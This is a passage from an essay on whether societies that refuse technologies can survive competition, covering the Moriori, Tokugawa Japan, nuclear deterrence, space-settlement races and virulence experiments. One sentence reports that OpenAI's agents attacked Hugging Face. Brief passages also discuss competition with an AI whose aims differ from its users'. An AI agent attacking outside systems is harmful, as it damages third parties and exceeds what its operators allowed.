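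Japan therefore lost by emulation, the mildest of the four ways. It was partly lucky, because the Americans wanted ports, coal and trade rather than land for settlers, which gave the Japanese years to learn. They had also kept some of the skills they needed. Engineers in the Saga domain were casting iron cannon from a Dutch manual before Perry arrived.

### The Moriori

The ancestors of the Moriori settled the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, between 1000 and 1400, and a chief named Nunuku later forbade killing in war. The Moriori had renounced a practice rather than a technology, but this handicapped them as giving up a weapon would. Their isolation kept the handicap from mattering for centuries, but it did not last. The first European ship arrived in 1791, and sealers and whalers followed, some of them with Māori crew members who took news of the islands home.

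In late 1835 about 900 people from two Māori tribes crossed from Wellington on a British ship, the Rodney, in two trips of a few days each. According to the New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021* (2021), they had heard that the islands were attractive and believed that the Moriori would offer little resistance. They arrived weak from an overcrowded voyage, and the Moriori fed and nursed them. According to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, 1,000 Moriori men met in council when the newcomers' intentions became clear. The younger men wanted to fight and pointed out that they outnumbered the invaders two to one. The elders replied that Nunuku's law was a covenant with their gods, and the elders prevailed.

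The invaders killed about 300 people, a sixth of the population, and enslaved the rest. Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* gives a lower count of over 200 killed. The Moriori had numbered at least 2,000 before European contact. Their elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, and only 101 Moriori were left in 1862. By 1901 there were 31 on the main island. According to New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill*, Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri, whose forebears were among the invaders, questioned the historical account when Parliament was considering the Act, but the committee judged it accurate. The Moriori survive today, with 872 adults and 860 children on the register of the Moriori trust, according to Te Tari Whakatau, the government office for such settlements.

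The law of peace explains only part of the disaster. The initial killings account for about a fifth of the recorded deaths. Slavery, despair and imported disease caused most of the others, and disease would have killed many Moriori in any case. The Moriori might also have lost a war, because the invaders had muskets and recent experience of fighting, while no Moriori had fought a war for some 24 generations. Their best chance was probably just after the invaders landed, when the Moriori outnumbered them two to one and the invaders had just got off a crowded ship.

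The fame of the Moriori law helped to attract the invaders. An actor that restrains itself and makes its weakness known gives up deterrence as well as strength. The Moriori also had only weeks to reconsider, and they regarded their law as sacred. The Tokugawa government, by contrast, could drop its ban on large ships as soon as the ban became dangerous. Distance protected both societies until other people's ships improved, which neither could prevent.

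### The Sentinelese

Distance no longer protects the Sentinelese, who live on an island about ten kilometres wide in the Andaman Sea, two hours by boat from a city of more than 100,000 people. The Indian government estimates that there are 50 of them. They drive off visitors with bows and arrows, and in 2018 they killed an American missionary. Nobody outside the island knows what they think of modern technology, so they are restrainers only in the loose sense that they refuse contact with the people who have it. (They do make arrowheads from the iron of wrecked ships.)

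The Sentinelese could not stop the Indian state with arrows, but the state keeps everyone else away from them. The Government of India's *Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation, 1956* names them among the tribes it protects and allows officials to reserve land for them. Police enforce an exclusion zone that extends five kilometres out to sea. This policy, known as "eyes on, hands off", is fairly new. From the 1960s to the 1980s, according to National Geographic's *North Sentinelese people*, the authorities tried to "pacify" the islanders with coconuts, bananas and plastic toys.

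Even a well-meant policy of isolation doesn't keep everyone out. In Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India’s last ‘uncontacted’ tribe*, the police chief admits that poachers have entered the restricted area, and in 2025 an American seeking fame on YouTube landed for five minutes. Anstice Justin, an anthropologist who visited more than 30 times on official missions, now thinks careful contact might protect the islanders better than isolation. The rights group Survival International disagrees, pointing out that the neighbouring Great Andamanese population fell by as much as 99 percent after outsiders brought diseases.

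Toleration also depends on what the stronger party would gain by ending it. India gives up almost nothing by leaving North Sentinel alone. Great Nicobar, in the same island territory, is near one of the world's busiest shipping lanes, and the government is spending $9 billion on a port, an airport and a city there. Critics fear for the island's indigenous people, as Khandekar and Nair (2026) report in *It's one of the world's most isolated islands. Here come the bulldozers*. If a similar port had made sense on North Sentinel, the government might not have kept the exclusion zone.

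### How long a defensive advantage lasts

A society with a defensive advantage depends less on the goodwill of others. Assadi argues that if defence is strongly and stably easier than attack, each group can live as it likes without an agreement or a world government, because it can ignore its competitors without losing its future.

"Stably" matters as much as "strongly" here. Suppose that Lowland needs k times Upland's strength to conquer it, that the two start out equal, and that Lowland grows faster by g a year. Upland is then safe for

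years of safety = ln(k) / g

A requirement of 1,000 to 1 protects Upland for only 690 years if the gap is one percentage point, or 69 years if it is ten points. No fixed ratio can protect Upland permanently if Lowland keeps pulling ahead. For permanent safety, k itself must grow by at least g a year, which means that Upland's defences have to improve relative to attack for as long as the gap lasts.

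Upland would be somewhat better off than this, because conquerors rarely commit everything they have. If Lowland would never spend more than 2 percent of its resources on taking Upland, and Upland would spend 20 percent on defending itself, Lowland has to be ten times larger than the formula assumes. That adds 230 years at a one-point gap. If growth eventually stops, a large fixed ratio might be enough after all.

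Assadi mentions a strategy that could avoid the problem. A group might compete as hard as anyone until defence becomes dominant, and only then adopt the way of life it prefers. For Upland, this would mean building engines now and banning them once its walls could not be breached. But it would have to use engines for generations first, and great-grandchildren who had grown up with them might see no reason to give them up. Assadi is unsure whether technology will ultimately favour defence, on Earth or between the stars, and whether people will forgo consumption today for such distant benefits.

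A defensive advantage also protects only what an actor that exercises restraint already holds. Tokugawa Japan kept its islands but had no influence over how Europeans divided the Americas.

### A small nuclear deterrent

Nuclear weapons give a small state something close to a defensive advantage. They can't hold a border, but they can threaten an invader with losses greater than the territory is worth, even with an arsenal smaller than the invader's. From the 1980s into the 2000s, China had only about twenty missiles that could reach the continental United States, which had thousands of warheads. No country tried to conquer China, though its size and conventional army were surely part of the reason.

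A state with such a deterrent can give up some other weapons, as the United States did with biological ones. It could probably also tolerate a slower economy for a long time, as North Korea has. But the threat is credible only when the stakes are enormous. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons, because nobody expected Britain to use them over a distant colony. A deterrent also weakens only the case for conquest. It does nothing about a shrinking share of world output, dependence on trade or the emigration of the young.

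A rival can weaken the deterrent by finding and destroying the weapons before their owner launches them, and by shooting down those that survive. Suppose Upland has fifty warheads and ten survive a surprise attack by Lowland, whose interceptors each have an even chance of hitting. If Lowland fires four interceptors at every warhead, the chance that at least one warhead gets through is about 48 percent. If it fires ten at every warhead, the chance is about 1 percent. That takes only sixty more interceptors, which a neighbour several times richer could easily pay for.

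Upland can respond cheaply by adding decoys. The calculation assumes that each interceptor hits or misses independently, but a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool them all. Hiding its arsenal is harder. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that precise missiles and better sensors were already making arsenals easier to destroy. China has since expanded its arsenal to more than 600 warheads by the Pentagon's 2024 count, and many analysts think it did so partly because it fears American precision weapons and missile defences.

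A state therefore cannot build a small deterrent once and rely on it while renouncing later technologies. North Korea has had to develop solid-fuelled missiles, which crews can launch faster, and mobile launchers to carry them. If a state forgoes a technology that greatly improves its rivals' sensors and interceptors, as advanced AI might, its deterrent could fail.

### Adopting only the defences

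Defenders have often had to adopt the weapons that threatened them. The land walls of Constantinople held for about a thousand years until Ottoman cannon breached them in 1453. When French guns did the same to Italian fortresses in the 1490s, engineers designed low, thick walls with projecting bastions, which restored much of the defenders' advantage. But these walls worked only with cannon mounted on the bastions, so a city that had banned gunpowder could not have used the design. The walls were also expensive. Siena spent so much on fortifications that it had little left for an army, and it lost its independence in 1555.

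The usual reply is that a restrainer can adopt defensive technologies and leave the rest. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, urged developers to favour technologies that protect people over those that help attackers. Switzerland, for example, studied nuclear weapons for decades and dropped the idea in 1988, but it built enough fallout shelters, which are purely defensive, for its whole population.

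Many defences, unlike a shelter, can also be used to cause harm. When the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, it kept a defensive programme, which had to work with dangerous germs to develop protection against them. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax that killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory. Forces built for defence can also be used later for conquest. Japan built its modern army and navy out of fear of being conquered, and within sixty years of Perry's arrival it had annexed Taiwan and Korea.

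How well selective adoption works depends on why the actor refused the technology. Upland banned engines to protect village life, so its assembly could allow a few dozen to haul guns to the mountain passes, where they would hardly affect the villages, and keep the ban everywhere else. If it had instead banned engines because a single one might burn down the whole valley, every engine in the passes would bring back that danger.

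## Space settlement and actors that only want to grow

Distance sheltered Tokugawa Japan for two centuries, and the nearest star is about 200 billion times as far from Earth as Japan is from Korea. Distances that great might let every settlement in space live as it liked, but they also make it very hard to enforce a claim to an empty star system. If whoever arrives first can keep it, faster settlers may take everything worth having before those who hold back get there.

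### Why a frontier selects for speed

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, built an economic model of this race, partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. In the model, settlers send out "seeds", probes that can each found a colony, towards "oases" such as stars. A seed that lands grows into a colony, which uses the local resources to launch seeds of its own. The number of seeds from each colony that survive the flight is

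G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources the colony has gathered by the time it launches, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. Waiting longer increases R, and flying further increases A.

Suppose a colony's resources double every ten years, and it waits until it can launch 100 seeds, of which two survive. A colony that launches five years earlier can send only 71, of which 1.4 survive on average. Its descendants still multiply, and they gain five years at every stop. After a hundred stops they are 500 years ahead and have first choice of the oases. But colonies that launch even earlier can overtake them in the same way, and this continues until only one seed from each colony survives on average. Colonies that launched any earlier would die out.

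The settlers who keep up the highest average speed without dying out therefore come to occupy Hanson's frontier, even if no settler valued speed at the start. In his essay *The Great Filter*, settlers who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered. A settler who refuses a technology that speeds up growth or toughens seeds has a smaller R or a larger A, and has to wait longer at each stop to make up for it. If an ordinary seed has a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving, halving the danger per light-year raises the chance to one in a million, so a colony would gain by spending up to a million times as many resources on the tougher seed.

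The model assumes that settlers differ in what they want, that each colony decides for itself, and that the wave of settlement travels a long way before it meets another. It also assumes that technology has stopped improving, that oases are alike, and that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases. The last assumption matters most for restraint, because an enforcer could remove the reward for arriving first. According to *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), our descendants' behaviour depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

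The settlers use up whatever supports rapid growth and move on, leaving resources that would take too long to exploit, which might include most of a star's mass and light. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the thick trunks. Colonists who fall behind still hurry after the frontier if they keep their ancestors' preferences. The computer scientist Wei Dai suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders and leave the interior nearly untouched. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) doubted that this would last very long but said that somebody would have to work out a model.

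The resources the first wave leaves behind could support a slower way of life. Hanson allows for a later wave of settlers who want those resources, and says that neglecting them is perhaps his paper's most serious gap. A later wave moving at 79 percent of the first wave's speed would cover about half as much volume by any given date. So restrainers might survive in large numbers behind the frontier if they could live on slow resources and the people ahead of them never came back.

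### Claiming the solar system

A race for resources could begin within the solar system. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest would have an enormous advantage over one limited to Earth. In an essay for Forethought, Davidson suggests that a country could use a temporary lead in technology, wealth or arms to seize the solar system's unclaimed resources, and could then probably control what lies beyond it.

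This undermines a late adopter's best hope, which is to catch up once its rivals reach a ceiling. If Upland started two years late and had a sixtieth of Lowland's output when Lowland stopped growing, and the two countries then divided the solar system in proportion to their output, Upland would get less than 2 percent. Its technology would match Lowland's two years later, but its share of the resources would not change.

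Davidson doesn't settle whether the leader could take more than its proportional share. A country with 60 percent of world output might claim 60 percent of the solar system, or it might claim over 90 percent by getting there first. Other countries would have strong reason to resist if they expected this, although the leader might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming celestial bodies, but it has no enforcement mechanism.

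### Copying a rival's strategy

Restrainers could avoid falling behind in these races if they could compete now and pursue their own aims later. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considered competition between people and an AI whose aims they do not share. He assumed that whatever strategy the AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning power they can later use for any purpose. The name comes from mathematics, where one can sometimes prove that a player is not at a disadvantage by showing that the player could use the opponent's strategy. Christiano offered the idea as a premise for other arguments and did not claim to have proved it.

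Carl Shulman, who worked with Armstrong and Bostrom on the model of an AI race, had earlier applied similar reasoning to space. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations, one that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and one that wants only to expand. The first can expand almost as fast as the second if it waits to create happy lives until its probes have reached the most distant galaxies. Its probes need some extra instructions, but they already carry so much equipment and data that the addition might slow them by only a trillionth. Over ten billion light-years, they would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year. Hanson accepted the logic but said the plan needs a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a person who has it.

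Patience can even be an advantage. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, compares two groups racing to a target 200 light-years away. One spends 80 percent of a solar system's resources on an immediate launch and arrives in 240 years. The other has the remaining 20 percent and would take 361 years if it also launched at once. If it first gathers resources from nearby stars, it can build much faster probes and arrive after 214 years. It has to gather for at least 7 years but no more than 40. The richer group could do the same and would then win.

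Wei Dai objected to Christiano that people may be unable to copy a strategy too complex for them to understand, and that an AI that respects its users' mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't. Dai also argued that postponing some values may sacrifice a great deal, so equal influence later would not make up for the delay. Christiano conceded that people who care less about the distant future will end up with less influence over it, and he worried that some would hand their resources to an AI with other aims because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

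### Aims can wait, but a refusal cannot

Strategy-stealing works for restraint about ends, meaning restraint in what an actor does with its resources. If Upland wanted quiet villages on every suitable planet, it could send out engine-driven probes for a billion years before building any villages and still get what it wanted. Assadi's suggestion that a group compete hard until defence becomes dominant relies on the same kind of postponement.

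Technological restraint is a restriction on means. An actor that refuses a technology cannot copy a strategy that depends on it without giving up the refusal, and an actor that plans to refuse later is an adopter until then. Shulman's argument is therefore much less useful to restrainers than it first appears, because his patient civilisation is itself an adopter and differs only in what it plans to do once it has finished expanding.

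As with engines in the mountain passes, Upland's options depend on why it refuses them. It could allow engines on probes that never come near a village, but if it believed that building an engine is wrong anywhere, it could not postpone its objection.

Refusing AGI would put a state at an especially large disadvantage. A signal takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star, so a probe would have to land, mine, build and make repairs without waiting for instructions. A state that refused machines that could do this could send people instead, but their ships would need food, air and living space, and would almost certainly be heavier and slower.

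Actors that postpone their aims must also still hold them when they can finally act on them. Machines may manage this better than people because they can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, so Shulman expects far less mutation than in living things. But the original instructions may be mistaken or cover too few situations, and reliable copying would not fix that.

### Rivals with nothing to gain from an agreement

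Carlsmith distinguishes arms races from competition with rivals that want growth for its own sake, a distinction that is especially important in space. Two civilisations in an arms race that burn whole star systems to reach the next galaxy slightly sooner could both keep more by agreeing to slow down. This is a coordination problem, and Carlsmith hopes better technology will help them make credible commitments.

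Carlsmith calls actors that want only to grow and consume "locusts", though he later regretted using a word that suggests pests. An AI that wanted to turn galaxies into paperclips would have a reason not to burn them, since a burnt galaxy makes no paperclips. A locust would willingly burn a galaxy to travel 1 percent faster, and a rival that wants to use the galaxy can't match that speed without destroying it. Promising to slow down if the locusts do too would achieve nothing, and neither would proposing to limit weapons, because locusts would enjoy building them.

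Locusts are an extreme case. Carlsmith lists several less exotic reasons why an actor with good values might be unable to keep up. Most of them concern means, so waiting doesn't remove them:

| Source of disadvantage | Example | Would postponing its aims help the careful actor? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral rules | It will not lie, cheat or steal, but its rivals will | No |
| Harmful strategies | The most competitive method involves suffering, exploitation or tyranny | No, because the harm comes first |
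| Something fragile to protect | It has to keep biological humans alive | Only if they are safe in the meantime |
| Guarding against changes in values | It spends resources to keep its aims intact, while rivals let theirs drift | No |
| Persuasion | Its values are harder to spread than a rival's | No |
| Caution and reflection | It stops to think while rivals act | Partly, at the risk of irreversible mistakes |

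An actor can lose to competitors for any of these reasons without having refused a particular technology. Carlsmith also doubts that the success of liberal societies proves much about political methods, because a hundred years is a short trial and people have tried few of the possible arrangements.

The list is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Carlsmith admits that he can choose any imaginary rival, and it is nearly always possible to imagine one with an advantage. Real competitors may have moral rules of their own or something fragile to protect, and anyone able to create a pure locust may never do so. A gradual shift is the more plausible danger. Actors that come to value growth for its own sake gain a small advantage over those that value it for what it brings, so they become slightly more common with each round of competition.

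Carlsmith's remedy is to prevent or limit the competition. A society might forbid anyone to create agents with locust-like values, or limit space settlement, reproduction, technical progress and military power. He finds these measures frightening and compares them to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. Anyone with the power to enforce them could become a tyrant. Even a well-meaning authority might be incompetent, or act like a guild that keeps better competitors out, and the world might stop learning. The controls might fail because competition would continue inside whatever institution ran them. They also would not stop locusts from other civilisations, though Carlsmith guesses that the reachable universe contains none.

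He still concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of control over locust-like competitors. The case for so much control is weaker if restrainers could keep up without it. Whether they could depends on how much more slowly they would spread and whether they could defend what they reached.

### How small a handicap has to be

Shulman estimates that extra aims might slow a probe by a trillionth. This is reassuring because the reachable universe is finite, so such a small handicap can't build up into a decisive one. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, even a probe moving at nearly the speed of light can't reach galaxies that are now more than about 15 billion light-years away.

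It has to be extremely small, though. Suppose that two civilisations ten light-years apart start to expand at the same moment, and that one travels slower by a fraction ε. If we ignore the expansion of space during the journey, the slower one arrives first everywhere inside a sphere of radius

10 / (2ε) light-years

with its home near the edge. Its share of the reachable universe is then:

| Speed handicap | Radius of the sphere | Share of the reachable universe |
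|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 5,000 light-years | Almost none |
| One in a million | 5 million light-years | Almost none |
| One in a billion | 5 billion light-years | 3 percent |
| One in ten billion | 50 billion light-years | 44 percent |
| One in a trillion | 5 trillion light-years | Almost 50 percent |

A slower engine could easily reduce a civilisation's speed of expansion by one part in a thousand. The civilisation could still settle hundreds of millions of stars, which is plenty if it only wants to live in its own way, but it would have practically no influence over the rest of the universe.

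If two civilisations both travel at nearly the speed of light, a five-year delay reduces the later one's share from a half to a quarter, and a ten-year delay reduces it to nothing. Two countries on the same planet start from almost the same point, so the later one would get only what the earlier one missed, unless it travelled faster. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, a speed increase of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. A civilisation could therefore make up for a pause if it used the time to build better probes, but it could not make up for permanently refusing to use them.

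Sandberg also suggests that physics might equalise the competitors. Richer groups can normally reach higher speeds and win everywhere, but dust and radiation set a speed limit beyond which a probe would not survive. Once both groups reach that limit, extra resources make neither faster, and luck decides the winner. Even a small shortfall in speed matters. A probe needs about three and a half times as much energy to travel at 99.9 percent of light speed as at 99 percent, for a speed gain of 0.9 percent. But in the race between neighbours, a group that chose the lower speed would arrive first only within a sphere of about 550 light-years in radius. The limit therefore protects a restrainer only if the technology it allows itself can reach that limit.

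The strength of selection also depends on how many stops settlers make. Hanson's settlers make many short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Sandberg considers probes that fly directly to distant galaxies, which means few generations and less time for reckless settlers to replace careful ones. He expects launches to consume only a small part of what settlers can reach, except in a race at the speed limit, where groups might launch huge numbers of probes as lottery tickets. He thinks settlers would need to agree on ground rules before they lose contact, because conflict or hasty consumption could waste far more than the launches.

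### Attack and defence between the stars

Arriving first helps only if a settler can keep what it has claimed. Many people who discuss the subject expect interstellar defence to be easier than attack, because an attacker has to send forces a very long way while a defender can prepare with all the resources of its star system. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80 percent, and guessed that unrestrained competition with locusts would therefore waste only about a fifth of the future's potential value. Carlsmith is struck by how confident people are about this.

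Sandberg assumes that nobody can take claimed resources, because a defender able to turn matter into energy could destroy its own star system before an invader captured it. The invader would then have made the journey for nothing. This resembles a small nuclear deterrent and has similar weaknesses. It works only on an invader that wants the resources and believes the threat. An invader may not believe that settlers would destroy a planet they love, and settlers that have refused the necessary technology can't make the threat at all.

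Large structures in space might also be easy targets because they cannot dodge. If attackers could make stars explode, defenders would need far more than a modest garrison. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If someone could trigger it deliberately, even an actor with very few resources could threaten everybody.

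Most of these claims are conjectures. Physicists have strong evidence that nothing travels faster than light and that the expansion of space puts most galaxies beyond reach, but nobody has built a self-copying probe, turned matter into energy with perfect efficiency or tested what a grain of dust does to a spacecraft near light speed. Estimates of how much refusing a particular technology would handicap an actor are also guesses, as are predictions of how an interstellar war would end. It would be unwise to give up a technology on Earth in the belief that interstellar defence will protect one's descendants, or to adopt a dangerous one only because that defence might fail.

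### Whether a fully competitive future would be bad

If restrainers and everyone else with aims that don't help them grow lose, the result might be terrible. A common fear is that competition would remove consciousness, pleasure, leisure and care for the weak, because each uses resources that could go into growth. It might also cause vast suffering if suffering made workers more productive. Carlsmith argues that markets would offer little protection because they serve whoever can pay, which might be a population of unconscious machines trading with one another.

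Carlsmith also gives reasons to think this picture is too bleak. Even actors that only want to grow would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit rivals, so they would keep learning. Any mind that can model itself and the world may be conscious, in which case competition couldn't remove consciousness without making the mind less intelligent, though nobody understands consciousness well enough to say. If the terms of competition kept changing, the result might be an enormous variety of life instead of copies of one machine. Carlsmith still thinks the chance of a very bad outcome is high enough that people should not just let the competition run.

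Hanson worries more about what would happen if people suppressed the competition. A single world culture under one government would have little of the variety and selection that he thinks healthy cultural evolution needs. Its habits could become harmful, and there would be no rival culture to show a better way or to take over when it failed. Hanson has also suggested that a world government might permanently ban interstellar travel, because colonists beyond its control could change and return as competitors. Such a ban would protect people from evolved rivals but leave the universe almost empty.

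Hanson also asks why people today should expect their descendants to share their values. Ancient foragers would have found much of modern life repellent, yet few modern people wish that foragers could have forbidden it. A ban on further change would give one generation authority over all later ones, and that generation might be wrong. This argument is strong against freezing today's customs but weaker against a ban on creating unconscious replicators, because if they took over, no later generation could enjoy the change.

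Both worries can be right, and the choice depends on the odds. Suppose the best future is worth 1, an empty universe 0, and a fully competitive future 0.2. If control would produce either the best future or an empty universe, it is the better bet when its chance of success is above 20 percent. If failure would mean a lasting tyranny worth −0.5, the chance has to be above about 47 percent. If the competitive future would be worse than an empty universe, even a poor chance of successful control might justify the attempt. Nobody can measure these values, but the example shows why two people who both dread a universe filled with actors that only want to grow may disagree about whether to give anyone the power to prevent it.

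## When reckless actors destroy themselves

A state or settlement gains little from faster growth if its own technology then destroys it. The argument that restraint loses depends on adopters surviving the technologies they adopt, but the damage from disasters may outweigh their gains from faster growth.

### How much danger cancels an advantage

Suppose that many separate actors have adopted a technology and many others have refused it. Adopters grow faster by s a year, but each also has a yearly chance h of destroying itself and nobody else. As a group, adopters then outgrow restrainers by only s − h, which takes the place of g in the share equation. Restraint gains ground whenever

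h > s

Take 100 adopters and 100 restrainers of equal size, and let s be 1 percent. After a century, each surviving adopter is 2.7 times as large as a restrainer, but the number of survivors depends on the hazard:

| After 100 years | h = 0.5 percent | h = 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters still in existence | 61 | 13 |
| Their combined size, if the restrainers' is 100 | 165 | 36 |
| Restrainers' share of the total | 38 percent | 74 percent |

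An observer could easily draw the wrong lesson from the second case, because all 13 remaining adopters are much larger than any restrainer. Smaller disasters make the condition harder to meet. If a typical disaster halves an adopter instead of destroying it, h must be more than twice s.

The condition describes averages over many actors, so it is a poor guide to a valley with only two states. Even at a hazard of 0.5 percent, Lowland has a 50 percent chance of destroying itself within about 140 years, but Upland has to stay independent until that happens. If Lowland could conquer Upland once it was three times as large, which takes 110 years at a one-point gap in growth rates, there would be a 42 percent chance that Lowland destroyed itself first. At a hazard of 2 percent, the chance would be 89 percent.

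Growth alone can't preserve adopters forever. If none of the 100 ever divided or founded a colony, the last would fail after an average of about 1,000 years, even at the lower hazard, and only restrainers would remain. Adopters can last by founding new communities faster than the old ones fail, or by making the technology safer. An adopter whose hazard starts at 2 percent and shrinks by a fiftieth each year has a 37 percent chance of never destroying itself.

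### When one failure kills everyone

So far, we have assumed that an adopter's disaster harms only that adopter. Suppose instead that each of five adopters has a 0.5 percent chance per year of a failure that kills everyone. The chance of getting through a century without such a failure is 0.995 to the power of 500, or about 8 percent. In the other 92 percent of cases, restrainers die with everyone else, so selection doesn't favor restraint. It doesn't favor restraint if everyone survives either, because the adopters will have outgrown the restrainers as if the technology were safe.

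Upland would also gain little safety by holding back. If it joined the five as a sixth adopter, the chance of surviving the century would fall from 8 to 5 percent, and Upland would grow a percentage point faster in the meantime. When disasters are local, Upland's ban removes all the danger it faces. If a technology could kill everyone rather than only its owner, a state that cares only about itself therefore has less reason to refuse it but much more reason to stop others from using it.

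Many technologies could fail locally or globally, and only the local hazard offsets s. Suppose an adopter's total hazard is 2 percent a year, and three-quarters of it comes from failures that would kill everyone. The local hazard is then 0.5 percent a year, too small to cancel a one-point advantage. Adopters would keep gaining ground while each added 1.5 percentage points to everyone's annual risk.

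The hope that reckless actors will remove themselves depends on their failing without taking others down with them, and the technologies that people fear most are the least likely to meet that condition. Exhausted soil mostly harms the people who farmed it, but an engineered germ would spread across borders. AI failures can also reach outsiders, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

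### Who takes over the empty ground

Even when ruin is local, restrainers may not take over the land that reckless actors lose. Suppose the two groups hold equal amounts of land, adopters have a growth advantage (s) of 1 percent a year, disasters clear 2 percent of adopters' land each year (h), and somebody always resettles it. If restrainers take half of the cleared land, adopters lose a net 1 percent of their land a year and restrainers gain as much. This two-point difference outweighs the adopters' one-point growth advantage. But if other adopters take more than three-quarters of the cleared land, the restrainers' share shrinks even though h is still twice s.

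When a reckless actor destroys itself, its reckless neighbours are well placed to settle the empty land, because they grow faster and have more settlers to spare. Restrained actors may not want the land if they value a quiet life over expansion.

Neighbours have often taken over after a society collapsed, but a technology has rarely caused the collapse. *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained* (Jackson and Criado-Perez, 2024) describes how Persia reorganised Babylon's administration after conquering the city in 539 BC, and how several kingdoms divided up the resources of the western Roman Empire. Neither Persia nor these kingdoms were particularly known for restraint.

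### Viruses that hold back

Biologists have tested these ideas on viruses that infect bacteria. A virus that kills its hosts quickly beats a slower one in the same container, but it soon runs out of hosts. Benjamin Kerr and colleagues studied this conflict in an experiment published in Nature in 2006.

They spread the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and a virus called T4 unevenly over the 192 small wells of two laboratory plates. At regular intervals they moved a sample from each well into fresh liquid and let some bacteria and viruses migrate between wells. Migrants could come only from neighbouring wells in one treatment, and from any well on either plate in the other.

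Slower-exploiting viruses won when migration was local, and fast killers evolved when it was unrestricted. With local migration, a cluster of fast killers wiped out the bacteria around it and ran out of hosts, while slower viruses still had hosts nearby. With unrestricted migration, fast killers could reach distant wells full of healthy bacteria. Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues (2010), in *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, traced fast killing to mutations at a single place in the virus's genes. These mutants were more common under unrestricted migration, although they produced fewer offspring overall.

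Limited movement alone is not enough. Nahum, Harding and Kerr (2011), in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, used three strains of *E. coli*. One strain made a poison that killed a sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrew a resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrew the poisoner. If the resistant strain grew faster, it displaced more poisoners, which let the sensitive strain spread and displace the resistant strain.

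Nahum and colleagues let the resistant strain evolve under three conditions. It ended up with the slowest growth when it lived with both other strains and migrated only to neighbouring wells. It evolved faster growth when it could migrate anywhere, and when it lived alone with local migration. Restraint evolved only when fast growth carried a penalty and neighbours were similar enough that the penalty fell mainly on the fast growers.

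Even when reckless groups destroy themselves, a reckless newcomer can take over a restrained group from inside. *Challenges in predicting the evolutionary maintenance of a phage transgene* notes that for restraint to last, groups have to disperse and start afresh often enough that selfish mutants don't have time to invade. A country that bans a technology has a similar problem if a few of its citizens can secretly profit from it.

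The general result has exceptions. *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review, reports a broad theoretical consensus that restricted movement favours milder parasites. But *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations* reports a counter-example from an experiment with a different virus and bacterium. That virus kills quickly only when several copies infect the same cell, so competition inside cells matters as well as competition between wells. *Metapopulation heterogeneities in host mobility, productivity, and immunocompetency always increase virulence* finds in a mathematical model that differences between host populations favour more harmful parasites. Restraint may therefore be less likely to survive among very unequal countries than among identical wells.

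### When selection kills a whole population

A trait can spread because it helps its bearers against their neighbours and still leave the population unable to survive. Biologists call this evolutionary suicide. *Evolutionary suicide* (2005), a review of the theory by Kalle Parvinen, uses the term for cases in which a population that could have lasted evolves traits that make its survival impossible. The idea goes back to J. B. S. Haldane, according to López-Sepulcre and Rankin, in *Can adaptation lead to extinction?*

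The usual mechanism is a tragedy of the commons, which Rankin (2007) defines as competition that reduces the resource the competitors want and leaves the whole group worse off. For example, fish that eat a little more than their neighbours leave more offspring, so each generation eats more than the last. The food supply shrinks gradually at first. In many models it then reaches a tipping point beyond which no stable population is possible, and the fish die out, even though eating more than their neighbours benefited individual fish at every stage.

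*Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) shows that selection can drive a population to extinction even when the value of a trait does not depend on what everyone else is doing. Parvinen and Dieckmann explain that earlier models relied on this dependence, which separates an individual's interests from those of the population.

There is little evidence from outside the models. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists large bodies in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals as traits that may help individuals while making their species more likely to die out. The clearest demonstration is a 2003 laboratory experiment in which Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer mixed ordinary soil bacteria, which cooperate to form spores when they starve, with cheats that exploited the others' efforts. Some cheats destroyed only themselves,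 as in the case of local ruin, while others drove the entire mixture extinct.

If species with self-destructive traits die out more often, selection between species can favour restraint even though selection within each species opposes it. This again requires a long time and many species that survive or die out independently. Humanity is one species on one planet, with no other population to replace it.

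### What planning changes

Unlike viruses, states and firms can learn. If Lowland's neighbour blew itself up, Lowland might ban the engine the next day, so restraint could spread by imitation long before enough adopters had been destroyed for selection to favour it. Governments can also foresee a disaster, agree to avoid it, or repair a technology after a small accident. The viruses could do none of this, so the experiments are a poor guide to how fast restraint would spread among people.

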